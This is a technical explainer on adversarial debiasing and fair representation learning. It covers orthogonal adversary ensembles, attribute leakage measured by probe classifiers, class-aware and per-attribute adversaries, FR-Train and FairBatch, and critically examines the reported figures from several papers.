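Making an attacker bigger does not necessarily make it stronger, as an experiment in *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows. Their method uses noise instead of several adversaries. It adds two small modules to a frozen image model, one for the main task and one for the protected attribute, puts random noise on the output of the second, and joins the two outputs into one representation. They tested it on photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the main task and gender as the protected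 attribute. They averaged the attacker's accuracy over the two groups, so guessing scores 50%. Their usual attacker reached 51.7%, while one with ten hidden layers reached 51.1%.

The removal was less complete than those figures suggest. An attacker given only the main-task half of the representation, which has no added noise, reached 68.6%. The full representation contains that half, so an attacker given all of it could have matched this score by ignoring the rest. Neither of the attackers given the full representation learned to do this, and using ten layers did not help.

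Changing what the attacker received affected its accuracy far more than changing the attacker's size. The noise is random each time the model processes an image, so anyone who can run the model repeatedly can average it away. When Tang and colleagues averaged five draws, the attacker's accuracy rose to 62.0%, and with 50 draws it reached 92.3%. A low leakage score therefore measures only what the attackers tried so far could recover with the access they had, and the true amount of recoverable information can only be higher.

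## Making the adversaries learn different things

To keep the adversaries in an ensemble from learning the same features, Han and colleagues (2021) added a penalty that grows when two of them compute similar features from the same representation. An ensemble with this penalty is called an orthogonal ensemble.

### The difference loss, step by step

The main model starts from DeepMoji's vector of 2,304 numbers for each tweet. Two trainable layers turn it into a representation of 300 numbers, and a linear layer predicts the sentiment from that. Each adversary passes the same 300 numbers through two hidden layers of 256 units and predicts the race label from the second layer's outputs. The penalty applies to those outputs.

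For the encoder and main classifier, nothing changes from a plain ensemble with averaged losses. With k adversaries, they minimise

**L(y) − (λ/k)[L₁(g) + L₂(g) + … + L_k(g)]**

Each adversary still minimises its own prediction loss, but the adversaries now also minimise the difference loss:

**L_diff = λ_diff × (the sum of ‖H_iᵀH_j‖² over every i and j that differ)**

H_i is a table of adversary i's features, with one row per tweet in the batch and one column per hidden unit. Each entry of H_iᵀH_j is the result of multiplying a column of H_i by a column of H_j tweet by tweet and adding up the products. Each table has 256 columns, so there are 256 × 256 entries. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries.

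Suppose there are two adversaries with one hidden unit each, and a batch of four tweets. The first adversary's unit outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the second adversary's unit outputs the same numbers, the products are 1, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 4, and the penalty is 16. Reversing all the second unit's signs gives a sum of −4 and the same penalty, as it should, since the two units still separate the tweets in the same way. If the second unit instead outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero. The features are then orthogonal, and there is no penalty. (The formula counts each pair of adversaries twice, so the full loss for the identical pair would be 32 times λ_diff.)

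With more hidden units, copying another adversary's features in a different order doesn't lower the penalty. Reordering the columns, or applying any other rotation to them, leaves the sum of squares the same as for an identical copy.

The penalty comes from work on domain adaptation. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) split each image's representation into a part shared by two kinds of images, such as synthetic and real traffic signs, and a part private to each kind. The penalty kept the shared and private parts from overlapping. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on the new kind of image in all four tasks they tried, by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points.

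### Lowering the penalty without finding anything new

Adversaries can also reduce the penalty by shrinking their features. In the example's identical pair, halving both units' outputs makes each product 1/4 and the sum 1, which lowers the penalty from 16 to 1. If each adversary also doubles its output layer's weights, its predictions are unchanged.

Han and colleagues count this as an advantage. They say the penalty favours features that are both orthogonal and small, and that weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights from growing, determines how small. They attribute the point to Bousmalis and colleagues, but a footnote in the conference version of that paper rules it out. According to the footnote, Bousmalis and colleagues rescale each table to zero mean and unit length before computing the penalty, so shrinking the features has no effect on it. Their networks must also be able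 to reconstruct the original image from the two parts, which prevents the private part from shrinking to zero. Han and colleagues describe neither safeguard, so some of their method's benefit could come from smaller features rather than more varied ones. They could have separated these effects by testing an ensemble with a penalty only on feature size, but they did not.

Orthogonal features can also carry the same information. Suppose one adversary's unit outputs 1 for each AAE tweet and 0 for each SAE tweet, and the other adversary's unit does the reverse. One of the two is zero for every tweet, so their product is always zero and there is no penalty. Yet each unit reveals the race label perfectly, and an encoder that hides the label from one also hides it from the other.

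Subtracting the mean first, as Bousmalis and colleagues did, would catch this case, because the two units then become exact opposites. But the penalty would still detect only linear overlap. For example, over three tweets, one unit might output −1, 0 and 1, and the other 1, −2 and 1. The second unit is three times the square of the first, minus two, so it adds nothing that a non-linear network couldn't compute from the first. The penalty misses this because both units average zero and their products add up to zero.

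*Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) similarly argues that the orthogonality constraint in domain separation networks may be too weak to remove redundancy, partly because it never compares the private representations with one another. Han and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing every pair of adversaries.

Another approach is to compare the adversaries' gradients, since the adversaries influence the encoder only through them. *Estimating and Improving Fairness with Adversarial Learning* (2021) trains an adversary alongside a second module that predicts how fair the model is, and penalises the two when their gradients with respect to the shared features are not orthogonal. In the AAE/SAE example, a gradient penalty would detect that the two adversaries push the encoder in the same direction, even though their hidden features are orthogonal. However, *Controlling Directions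 Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) gives an example in which a non-linear function mixes two independent factors into the data, and orthogonal input gradients no longer guarantee that two classifiers rely on different factors.

### The experiment on Moji

Han and colleagues trained each model ten times on the skewed tweet data and tested it on balanced data. Both ensembles had three adversaries. Besides the TPR gap, which here compares how often the model recognises happy tweets in each group, they reported the true negative rate (TNR) gap, which makes the same comparison for sad tweets. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the ten runs:

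| Model | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) | TNR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.59 ± 0.05 | 31.81 ± 0.29 | 48.41 ± 0.27 |
| One adversary | 74.25 ± 0.39 | 13.01 ± 3.83 | 28.55 ± 3.60 |
| Plain ensemble | 74.08 ± 0.99 | 12.04 ± 3.50 | 31.76 ± 3.19 |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 74.52 ± 0.28 | 8.42 ± 1.84 | 24.74 ± 2.07 |

Most of the improvement came from the first adversary, which cut the TPR gap by almost 19 points. Adding two more adversaries of the same design had no clear benefit, since the TPR gap fell by one point but the TNR gap rose by three. With the penalty, the TPR gap was 4.6 points smaller than with one adversary, and the TNR gap was 3.8 points smaller. The standard error of each difference is about 1.3 points, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain these reductions. The accuracy differences among the three adversarial models are too small to mean much.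 The orthogonal ensemble also varied less from run to run, which matters when a model can be trained only once.

The TPR gap alone makes the orthogonal ensemble look fairer than it is. Its TNR gap was still nearly 25 points, about half the standard model's. The root mean square of the two average gaps was about 41 points for the standard model, 22 for one adversary, 24 for the plain ensemble and 18 for the orthogonal ensemble. On this measure, the plain ensemble was slightly worse than a single adversary.

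Han and colleagues explain the plain ensemble's result by saying that its adversaries tend to learn similar representations, so the ensemble acts like a single adversary. This is plausible, but they do not report how similar the adversaries' features were, with or without the penalty.

The tuning may also have favoured the orthogonal ensemble. They chose λ = 0.8 for one adversary and kept it for both ensembles. Averaging weakens the adversaries' effect on the encoder when their gradients disagree, so the plain ensemble may have needed a higher λ. The orthogonal ensemble used the same λ, but they also tuned a second setting for it, λ_diff, over a grid from 0.0001 to 10,000. For the single adversary, they chose the λ that gave the best sentiment accuracy, which may not have given the smallest gaps. A fairer comparison would tune λ separately for each method and give all three the same number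 of trials.

### How many adversaries, and how strong a penalty

Han and colleagues also varied λ_diff for ensembles of three, five and eight adversaries. When λ_diff was very small, the ensembles behaved as they would without the penalty, and all three sizes performed about equally well. Using more than three adversaries therefore required more computation for little improvement. Stacey and colleagues had found much the same for natural language inference with a representation of similar size.

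Raising λ_diff helped up to a point. Beyond that, training put too much weight on making the adversaries orthogonal and they predicted race poorly, so accuracy fell and both gaps widened. Ensembles with more adversaries reached this point at a lower λ_diff because the formula sums the penalties instead of averaging them. Three adversaries contribute 6 terms, five contribute 20 and eight contribute 56. Dividing by the number of terms would make it easier to reuse settings across ensemble sizes. The value chosen for three adversaries was about 5,000, but this number is hard to interpret by itself because the size of the penalty depends on how far the features have shrunk.

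Training is also slower. On four datasets, Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, found that training an orthogonal ensemble of three adversaries took between 2.8 and 7.6 times as much GPU time as training the standard model.

### Smaller gaps, but the same leakage from the hidden layer

The adversaries read the 300-number representation, so one would expect that to be where race became harder to detect. It hardly did. Han and colleagues trained linear attackers on the representation and on the model's output:

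| Model | Leakage from the hidden layer | Leakage from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.56% | 70.09% |
| One adversary | 84.33% | 61.48% |
| Plain ensemble | 85.31% | 63.23% |
| Orthogonal ensemble | 84.52% | 61.09% |

The orthogonal ensemble cut leakage from the output by 9 points but leakage from the hidden layer by only 1. A single adversary did just as well on both, so the orthogonality penalty narrowed the gaps further by some means other than removing more information about race. The paper's introduction describes the leakage as "close to the lower-bound", but its discussion of the results concludes that none of the methods provides meaningful privacy.

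Output leakage on Moji is largely another measure of the TPR and TNR gaps, so its fall adds little to what they already show. A model trained on the skewed data will tend to label AAE tweets happy more often, whatever their true sentiment. Because the test set is balanced, the difference between the groups' "happy" rates is the average of the two gaps, or 40.1 points for the standard model. An attacker who guesses AAE whenever the model predicts "happy", and SAE otherwise, would be right 50 + 40.1/2 = 70.1% of the time. The measured leakage was 70.09%. For the orthogonal ensemble, the same calculation gives 58.3%, against a measured 61.09%. The remainder probably comes from the model's confidence, which the attacker could also use.

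A model can contain information about race without using it. The last layer is linear, so the choice between happy and sad depends on a single weighted sum of the 300 numbers, and race can be easy to predict from other combinations of them. For example, Han and colleagues merged DeepMoji's 64 emoji categories into happy and sad without training it on the skewed tweets, so it never learned from them to associate AAE with happiness. Its hidden layer leaked more than any other model's, at 92.07%, but its TPR gap of 0.52 points and TNR gap of 17.97 were both smaller than the orthogonal ensemble's. Its accuracy was only 61.44%, however, so it can't replace a trained classifier.

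Han and colleagues attributed the remaining leakage partly to DeepMoji's weights, which stayed fixed during training. They concluded that adversarial training cannot produce an unbiased hidden layer unless it also updates the pretrained model's weights.

That conclusion is too strong, because two trainable layers lie between DeepMoji and the representation, and they can discard anything DeepMoji passes on. In the same experiments, nullspace projection, which removes linearly readable information after training, reduced hidden-layer leakage to 66.64% with the same fixed encoder. In 2021, Shen and colleagues reduced leakage further without any adversary by testing a loss that pulls together the representations of tweets with the same sentiment and discourages tweets with the same race label from clustering. With DeepMoji still fixed, a linear attacker reached only 55.75%, compared with 81.98%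 for an orthogonal ensemble, and sentiment accuracy was slightly higher than the ensemble's.

A later experiment suggests that a non-linear attacker would not have found what the linear one missed. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) used a neural network as the attacker, again with DeepMoji fixed. Leakage was 87.9% for the standard model, 78.8% for the orthogonal ensemble and 54.2% for a version of the same contrastive loss. Removal is therefore possible with a fixed encoder, though the fixed encoder may make it harder for adversaries.

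A direct test would train the same orthogonal ensemble twice, once with DeepMoji fixed and once with its weights free to change, tuning λ separately for each and using the same attackers. If the fixed encoder is the cause, hidden-layer leakage should fall mainly in the second version. Elazar and Goldberg's results give some support to this explanation, since training their whole encoder against an adversary removed more than half of the leakage above chance on skewed data. But they used a different encoder, which leaked less to begin with.

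The problem could also lie in the adversaries. Han and colleagues gave them a learning rate one tenth of the main model's, so they may have lagged behind the encoder. Stacey and colleagues found that non-linear adversaries can also protect poorly against linear attackers. Raising the adversaries' learning rate would test the first possibility, and making some of them linear would test the second, while keeping DeepMoji fixed.

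### Whether less leakage means smaller gaps

On other datasets, leakage and gaps sometimes moved separately in the opposite way. The 2021 experiments by Shen and colleagues compared the standard model with an orthogonal ensemble on four datasets, averaging ten runs. The gap here combines all classes:

| Dataset and attribute | Hidden-layer leakage, standard | Hidden-layer leakage, orthogonal ensemble | Gap, standard | Gap, orthogonal ensemble |
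|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji, race | 85.8% | 82.0% | 40.2 | 30.6 |
| Hate speech in tweets, age | 62.7% | 58.4% | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Bios, gender | 99.2% | 71.4% | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| Activities in photographs, gender | 72.8% | 67.3% | 11.8 | 10.6 |

Leakage fell most on Bios, by 28 points, but the gap there did not change. The gap narrowed by far the most on Moji, where leakage fell least, by 4 points. Shen and colleagues suspected that having 28 occupations made the gap on Bios harder to close, so they repeated the experiment with only nurses and surgeons. This time the ensemble cut leakage by 9 points and the gap by 6, from 16.7 to 10.4.

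The Bios result also depends on how researchers choose among trained models. In 2021 Shen and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest gap among those close to the best achievable accuracy. In 2022 they chose the one with the lowest DTO, which weighs accuracy and fairness equally, and under that rule the orthogonal ensemble raised the Bios fairness score from 85.1 to 90.6. Even the Moji gap of 30.6 points is far above the figure of about 18 that the original experiment implies for the same method.

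In their 2022 paper, Shen and colleagues compared leakage with fairness for eight methods on Moji and Bios. One method gives the model the protected attribute as an extra input, so its representation leaks the attribute 100% of the time. On Moji its fairness score was 90.1, almost the same as the orthogonal ensemble's 90.4. On Bios, the method with the least leakage (76.3%) had a fairness score of 84.3, slightly below the standard model's. The correlation between low leakage and high fairness was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios, and Shen and colleagues concluded that a fair representation does not imply fair predictions.

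The examples support that conclusion better than the correlations do. Shen and colleagues fitted a distribution to each method's five runs and drew tens of thousands of random samples from these distributions, but the samples add no information beyond the original 40 runs per dataset. The correlation also depends on which methods they included. Across the eight average results on Moji, it is about 0.10, and it rises to about 0.25 without the model that receives the attribute. Neither figure measures how the gap changes as one method removes more information.

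*Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) reports that leakage and discrimination rose together in all the models it compared. But Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, showed that a language model's associations between protected attributes and value-laden words can be independent of how evenly it performs across groups.

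Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of fairness measure. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) points out that researchers first developed these methods to enforce demographic parity, which does not guarantee small TPR gaps.

For someone who only uses the sentiment predictions, the smaller gaps matter and leakage from the hidden layer does no direct harm. Leakage matters when someone else builds a new classifier on the representation, which was Edwards and Storkey's concern. A linear classifier trained on the orthogonal ensemble's representation can still identify the race label about 85% of the time.

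## Adversaries assigned to different classes, attributes or jobs

The orthogonality penalty encourages adversaries to differ but does not specify what each one should detect. Other researchers assign adversaries in advance to main-task classes, to protected attributes or, in one system, to two different problems.

### Why the adversary needs the correct label

An adversary that receives only the representation pushes the model towards demographic parity, which can force the model to make mistakes. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) starts from a lower bound on those mistakes. In the census data used in the paper, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. If the representation contains no information about gender, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least the difference, about 20 percentage points, so at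 least one group has an error rate of about 10% or more. On Moji's training data, which has an 80/20 skew, the two error rates would add up to at least 60 points.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by matching the groups within each class. High-earning men and women should have the same distribution of representations, as should low-earning men and women, but high earners can differ from low earners. Any classifier built on such representations satisfies equalized odds. The lower bound on errors no longer applies. They also proved that the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions can't exceed the difference under a perfect classifier.

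Matching within classes requires an adversary that uses the correct label, so the protection applies to only one main task. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) points out that equalized odds refers to a particular label, so nobody can build it into a representation whose later uses are unknown. Demographic parity does carry over to any later task. Giving the adversary the label therefore loses some of the reusability that Edwards and Storkey wanted from a representation.

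### Three ways to supply the label

The simplest way is to add the label to the adversary's input. Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, tried this on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute. Their adversary received the model's score for how likely a person was to reoffend, and whether the person did. However, their reported results come from a version without the label, which cut the racial gap in false negative rates from 27 points to 2 and in false positive rates from 15 to 1.

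The two aims nearly coincide on these records, so that success doesn't show that the label is unnecessary. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of Black defendants reoffended. Suppose a model flags 70% of those who reoffend and 30% of those who don't, whatever their race. It satisfies equalized odds, and its flagging rates for the two groups differ by only 0.129 × 0.4, or about 5 percentage points. On Moji's training data, a model with the same error rates would flag the two groups at rates 24 points apart.

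Adding the label to the input may also be too weak, as the earlier table of job applicants shows. Acceptance suggests group A among qualified applicants and group B among unqualified ones. A linear adversary, which adds the decision and the label with one fixed weight each, can't represent this. The two patterns cancel, training sets both weights to zero, and the encoder receives no gradient. Two separate adversaries, one for qualified applicants and one for unqualified applicants, would each predict the group correctly 60% of the time. A non-linear adversary with the label as an input could learn the same rule, but it would have to learn how to combine the decision and the label.

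Zhao and colleagues used one adversary for high earners and another for low earners, and weighted the losses so that each class counted equally, however rare it was. On the census data, their method reduced the equalized-odds gap more than an earlier method with one adversary. They attributed this partly to the second adversary and partly to a different loss function, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. When they also applied the equal weighting to the main task, the groups' error rates became almost equal at the highest adversarial weight, but the total error rose because only a quarter of the people were high earners.

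In 2022, Han and colleagues proposed the class-aware adversary, which combines both approaches. It has one projection, a small network, that processes every example, and another for each class. For a happy tweet, it computes

**features = shared projection(representation) + "happy" projection(representation)**

and predicts race from the sum. For a sad tweet, it replaces the second term with the "sad" projection. The shared part can learn clues to race that hold in both classes, and the class projections can learn the exceptions.

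The ordinary adversary has 181,202 parameters, which matches two layers of 300 units and a linear output for two groups. The class-aware adversary has 542,402 on Moji, which is exactly three such pairs of layers and one output. A single linear layer therefore follows the sum of the shared and class-specific projections, so the adversary's score is in effect a shared score plus a correction for the class. On Bios, the reported count of 5,057,402 matches 28 projections. This is probably slightly too low, because 28 occupations and a shared projection would need 29.

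### Whether the class-aware design explains the gain

A class-aware adversary is also much larger than an ordinary one, which might explain any improvement. Han and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary adversary enlarged to 680,450 parameters on Moji and 9,013,250 on Bios. They trained each design five times at many values of λ and kept the setting that was fairest on development data while giving up at most 5% of accuracy. DTO, the distance to the optimum, is the straight-line distance from a model's accuracy and fairness score to 100 for both, so lower is better:

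| Adversary | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji DTO | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.06 | 92.92 | 32.71 | 77.22 | 61.99 | 44.31 |
| Ordinary, enlarged | 72.47 | 92.02 | 28.66 | 77.88 | 62.06 | 43.92 |
| Label added to input | 67.89 | 93.73 | 32.72 | 77.64 | 59.88 | 45.93 |
| Separate for each class | 68.30 | 95.31 | 32.04 | 77.55 | 65.50 | 41.16 |
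| Class-aware | 70.30 | 95.19 | 30.09 | 77.64 | 63.71 | 42.63 |

The class-aware adversary improved fairness over the ordinary one by 2.3 points on Moji and 1.7 on Bios. With five runs of each, both gains are only slightly larger than their standard errors. Size alone doesn't explain the gains, since enlarging the ordinary adversary did not improve fairness on Moji and barely improved it on Bios.

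The enlarged adversary nevertheless has the best DTO on Moji. The class-aware model is 29.7 points short of perfect accuracy on that dataset and 4.8 short of perfect fairness, so accuracy accounts for about 97% of the squared distance, and a 3-point difference in fairness barely changes DTO. A user would choose the class-aware model if they needed a fairness score above 95, and the enlarged one if 92 were enough.

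The case for the class-aware design over separate adversaries is weaker. Han and colleagues argue that separate adversaries can't share what they learn, and they report that the class-aware design is significantly better, by about one DTO point. Averaged over both datasets and accuracy allowances of 5% and 10%, DTO is 37.0 for the class-aware adversary and 38.2 for separate ones. The enlarged ordinary adversary is better than either, with an average of 36.2.

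Failed training runs may explain much of the difference on Moji. At the 5% allowance, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.3 points for separate adversaries and 0.5 for the class-aware one. Four runs at about 73% and one at 50%, which is chance, would give almost exactly the reported average and spread. If that is what happened, the four successful runs had a DTO of about 28, better than the class-aware adversary's 30.1. Stable training is a real advantage, but one failure in five runs would be weak evidence that the class-aware adversary is more stable.

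A failed run can also make a method look fairer. A model that gives every tweet the same label treats both groups identically, so its fairness score is 100, and including that run raises the method's average fairness score.

On Bios, separate adversaries were fairer than the class-aware adversary at the 5% allowance, 65.5 to 63.7, though this difference is also within the variation between runs. At 10%, the class-aware adversary had a slightly better DTO, 42.6 to 43.0. The result at 5% is unexpected because sharing an adversary across classes ought to help most on Bios. The training data include only 221 rappers with both gender and economic status labelled, and about two of them are women from outside the wealthy economies, so an adversary that trains only on rappers has almost no examples of that group.

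Han and colleagues also reweighted the adversary's training examples so that each group counted equally within a class. They expected this to strengthen the adversary, but DTO got slightly worse in all four settings. Adding class projections to an orthogonal ensemble improved its DTO in all four settings, by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

### One adversary for each protected attribute

A person has several protected attributes at once, and the plainest way to handle them is to give each its own adversary. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, used the objective

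**L(y) − [λ₁L₁(g₁) + λ₂L₂(g₂) + … + λ_N L_N(g_N)]**

where each of the N attributes has its own adversary loss and its own weight. It looks like the formula for a plain ensemble, but each adversary now predicts something different.

They tested it on reviews from the website Trustpilot, predicting the star rating while hiding the author's age group, sex and country. The table shows how accurately a classifier predicted each attribute from the representation:

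| Adversaries in training | Age | Sex | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Age only | 61.1% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| Sex only | 61.8% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| Location only | 62.2% | 66.8% | 22.1% |
| All three | 61.8% | 62.5% | 28.1% |
| (Always guessing the most common group) | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20.0% |

Using all three adversaries together hid age and sex about as well as using each adversary alone, without making rating predictions worse. Location was harder to hide alongside the others. It could still be predicted 8 points better than by guessing, compared with 2 points when its adversary was used alone. Every adversary had a weight of 0.001, and a higher weight for location might have removed the difference.

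The adversaries also affected attributes they were not assigned to. Training against age alone cut the accuracy of predicting location by 12 points. Li and colleagues suggested that age is related to the other attributes. If so, removing clues to age would also remove clues to them.

These figures probably understate how much attribute information remains. For attributes with an adversary, Li and colleagues used that adversary as the attacker and tested it on new reviews. Later the same year, Elazar and Goldberg showed that an attacker trained after the encoder can recover more.

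In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to label words by part of speech, with adversaries for age and sex. The accuracy gap between writers over 45 and those under 35 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3, and accuracy rose for every group. The dataset had only 600 sentences, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

### Why fairness for each attribute can miss their combinations

Suppose an employer has equally many qualified applicants in each of four groups and accepts them at these rates:

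| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 60% |
| Women | 60% | 80% |

Among qualified applicants, the employer accepts 70% of both men and women, and 70% of both white and Black applicants. Yet the acceptance rate for Black men and white women is 20 percentage points lower than for white men and Black women.

Separate adversaries for gender and race can miss the same pattern. If one number in the representation is +1 for white men and Black women and −1 for everyone else, both adversaries do no better than chance. An adversary that predicts which of the four groups a person is in would be right 50% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance. Adding more adversaries for gender or race, or making them orthogonal, would not help, because neither attribute on its own can be predicted from that number.

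The usual remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. Han and colleagues did this on Bios with a single adversary that predicts four combinations of gender and economic status. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does it without an adversary, by matching the representations of every combination to one common distribution. It proves that a perfect match makes the representation independent of the combination and therefore of each attribute. As the table shows, a representation can be independent of each attribute separately but still depend on the combination.

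The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways to define groups. Four attributes with two values each give 8 groups if each attribute is taken alone, 16 if only full combinations count, and 80 if partial combinations are also included, such as "women under the median age" with any race or location. The paper tested nullspace projection and a constrained model, which is penalised during training when a group's TPR is too far from the overall TPR. It didn't test adversaries, but they could use the same three definitions.

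On 5,000 tweets, some of them hate speech, the standard model's TPR for the 80 groups differed from its overall TPR by 10.2 points on average and 33.8 at worst. The constrained models gave these results when allowed to lose at most 5% of predictive performance:

| Groups covered in training | Average difference, hate speech | Largest difference, hate speech | Average difference, nurses and surgeons | Largest difference, nurses and surgeons |
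|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attribute alone | 4.8 | 23.0 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
| Full combinations | 6.3 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| All, including partial | 5.9 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

Covering all 80 groups greatly helped the worst-off group in the hate-speech data, but covering each attribute alone gave the lowest average difference on both datasets. Training on single attributes can therefore reduce differences considerably in practice, even though it guarantees nothing for combinations of attributes. With nullspace projection, covering all 80 groups at this allowance increased the largest difference in the hate-speech data to 45.3 points.

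Small groups are a likely reason for the mixed results. If the 5,000 test tweets were spread evenly over 16 full combinations, each would have about 310, and only the hateful ones count towards its TPR. With so few tweets, a method that adjusts to every group's measured rate will partly be adjusting to chance variation.

In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) use counts from each batch to estimate how strongly the predictions depend on the combination of attributes, and add that estimate to the loss. If the aim is equal opportunity, they estimate this dependence within a class. They chose this method partly because adversarial training takes more computation. But each batch must contain enough people from every group, which is difficult with their celebrity photographs, where one combination has hundreds of times as many examples as another. An adversary doesn't need every group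 in every batch, though it too will learn little about a group that rarely appears.

### Two adversaries with different jobs

In all these designs the adversaries predict protected attributes. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adds a second adversary to detect corrupted training labels, because a fairness method might treat the corruption as more bias to correct and lose accuracy as a result. In the paper's example with ten loan applicants, changing two men's labels from "repays" to "defaults" lowers a fair classifier's accuracy from 80% to 60%.

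The fairness adversary predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's output. The robustness adversary compares two kinds of record: training examples paired with the classifier's predictions, and examples from a small, clean validation set paired with their correct labels. It learns to tell them apart. If bad labels have misled the classifier, its predictions won't follow the same pattern as the clean labels, and the robustness adversary can detect the difference. The classifier minimises

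**L(y) + λ₁ × fairness adversary's success + λ₂ × robustness adversary's success**

Roh and colleagues proved that the success of the best possible fairness adversary equals the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when the two are independent. An equivalent result holds for the robustness adversary.

The robustness adversary also weights the training examples, favouring those that resemble the clean data. It is unreliable early in training, so the weights should take effect only later. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021), a later account of the system, confirms this order. The formula in the original paper instead moves every weight towards 1 as the adversary improves, so it probably contains a misprint.

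To test each part, Roh and colleagues flipped labels equal to 10% of the training set in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, choosing the flips that would do the most damage. They measured fairness as the lower group's positive rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means demographic parity:

| Version | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, corrupted data | Fairness ratio, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
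| Full system | 67.6% | 67.0% | 0.85 |
| No example weights | 67.7% | 62.4% | 0.84 |
| No robustness adversary | 67.8% | 58.0% | 0.80 |
| No fairness adversary | 68.1% | 63.2% | 0.42 |

The robustness adversary raised accuracy by 4.4 points when it opposed the classifier and by another 4.6 when it also weighted the examples. It gave no improvement when the labels were clean. A simpler reweighting method did just as well on the corrupted data without a clean validation set, with 67.1% accuracy and a ratio of 0.84. When Roh and colleagues repeated their own system with ten random seeds, its average accuracy was 65.3%, so the 67.0% in the table came from a lucky run.

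The extra adversary also requires someone to collect the clean labels, which amounted to 5% of the training set in these experiments. Roh and colleagues paid crowd workers for them and averaged up to 11 answers per question. Using the true labels instead improved the fairness ratio to 0.90 but hardly changed accuracy.

In the paper's appendix, the fairness adversary also receives the correct label, so that training aims at equalized odds. On uncorrupted COMPAS data, the fairness ratios within the two classes rose from 0.43 and 0.56 to 0.72 and 0.96, while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 62.8%.

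### Recent systems for speech

Several recent uses of multiple adversaries involve speech, where a recording reveals a speaker's gender, age and accent along with the words. *EMO-Debias* (2025) compares methods for recognising emotions without gender bias, including an orthogonal ensemble of three adversaries. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) used gradient reversal on representations that identify speakers. This reduced leakage of gender, especially to linear attackers, but had limited effect on age and accent. It also made the system worse at verifying who was speaking, which is unsurprising because gender helps identify a speaker.

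*ROMPAR* (Avram, Antonie and colleagues, 2026) trained large speech recognisers on 14 hours of parliamentary speech from Romania and Moldova, with adversaries for age, gender and dialect. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 15.75% without adversaries. With all three at a constant weight, the error rate rose to 20.15%. When the weights shrank during training, it was 14.88%, lower than with any one adversary or with gender and dialect together.

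Avram and colleagues say the shrinking weights let the model remove information about speakers early and concentrate on transcription later. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the adversaries remain active until the end of training. With 11,912 training recordings, batches of 64 and 20 passes through the data, training takes about 3,700 steps. Over that many steps, the stated decay rate lowers the weight only from 0.5 to about 0.34. The original weight may simply have been too high, so a constant weight of 0.4 would be a useful comparison.

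The lower error rate is also not evidence of less bias. Avram and colleagues do not report separate error rates for women, older speakers or Moldovan speakers, or an attacker's accuracy on the finished model. The adversaries may have helped every group equally by making the recogniser less likely to overfit the voices in a small training set.

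## FairBatch and adjusting the mix of examples during training

Adversarial methods add a second network that opposes the model. Another approach leaves the model and its loss function unchanged and adjusts how often training uses each kind of example. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), by the four researchers who built FR-Train, adjusts these frequencies during training. If the model does worse on one group, the next batches contain more of that group's examples. A programmer can add the method by replacing the line of code that selects batches.

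FairBatch and adversarial debiasing both require the protected attribute during training but not afterwards. An adversary is used to hide the attribute, but FairBatch does nothing to hide it, so there is no reason to expect less leakage with FairBatch.

### Two nested optimizations

A model normally trains on small random batches, and the gradient from each batch estimates the gradient of the average loss over all the training data. If training draws some examples more often than others, the batch gradient estimates the gradient of a weighted average loss, where each example's weight is the probability of drawing it. Changing the mix of examples therefore changes what the model minimises, even though the loss function stays the same.

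This creates one optimization problem inside another, which is called bilevel optimization. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the best model for a given mix. The outer problem is to find the mix whose trained model has the smallest gap between groups.

For equal opportunity, the gap concerns only examples whose correct label is positive. Let f be the model's average loss on positive examples from group 0, g its average loss on positive examples from group 1, and h its average loss on negative examples. If a share c of the training examples is positive, the inner problem is to choose the model's weights that

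**minimise λf + (c − λ)g + (1 − c)h**

and the outer problem is to choose the λ between 0 and c that will

**minimise |f − g|**

for the model that results. Here λ is the share of draws that come from group 0's positive examples, and has nothing to do with the adversarial weight in earlier sections. Raising λ takes draws away from group 1's positive examples only. The overall balance between positive and negative examples stays the same.

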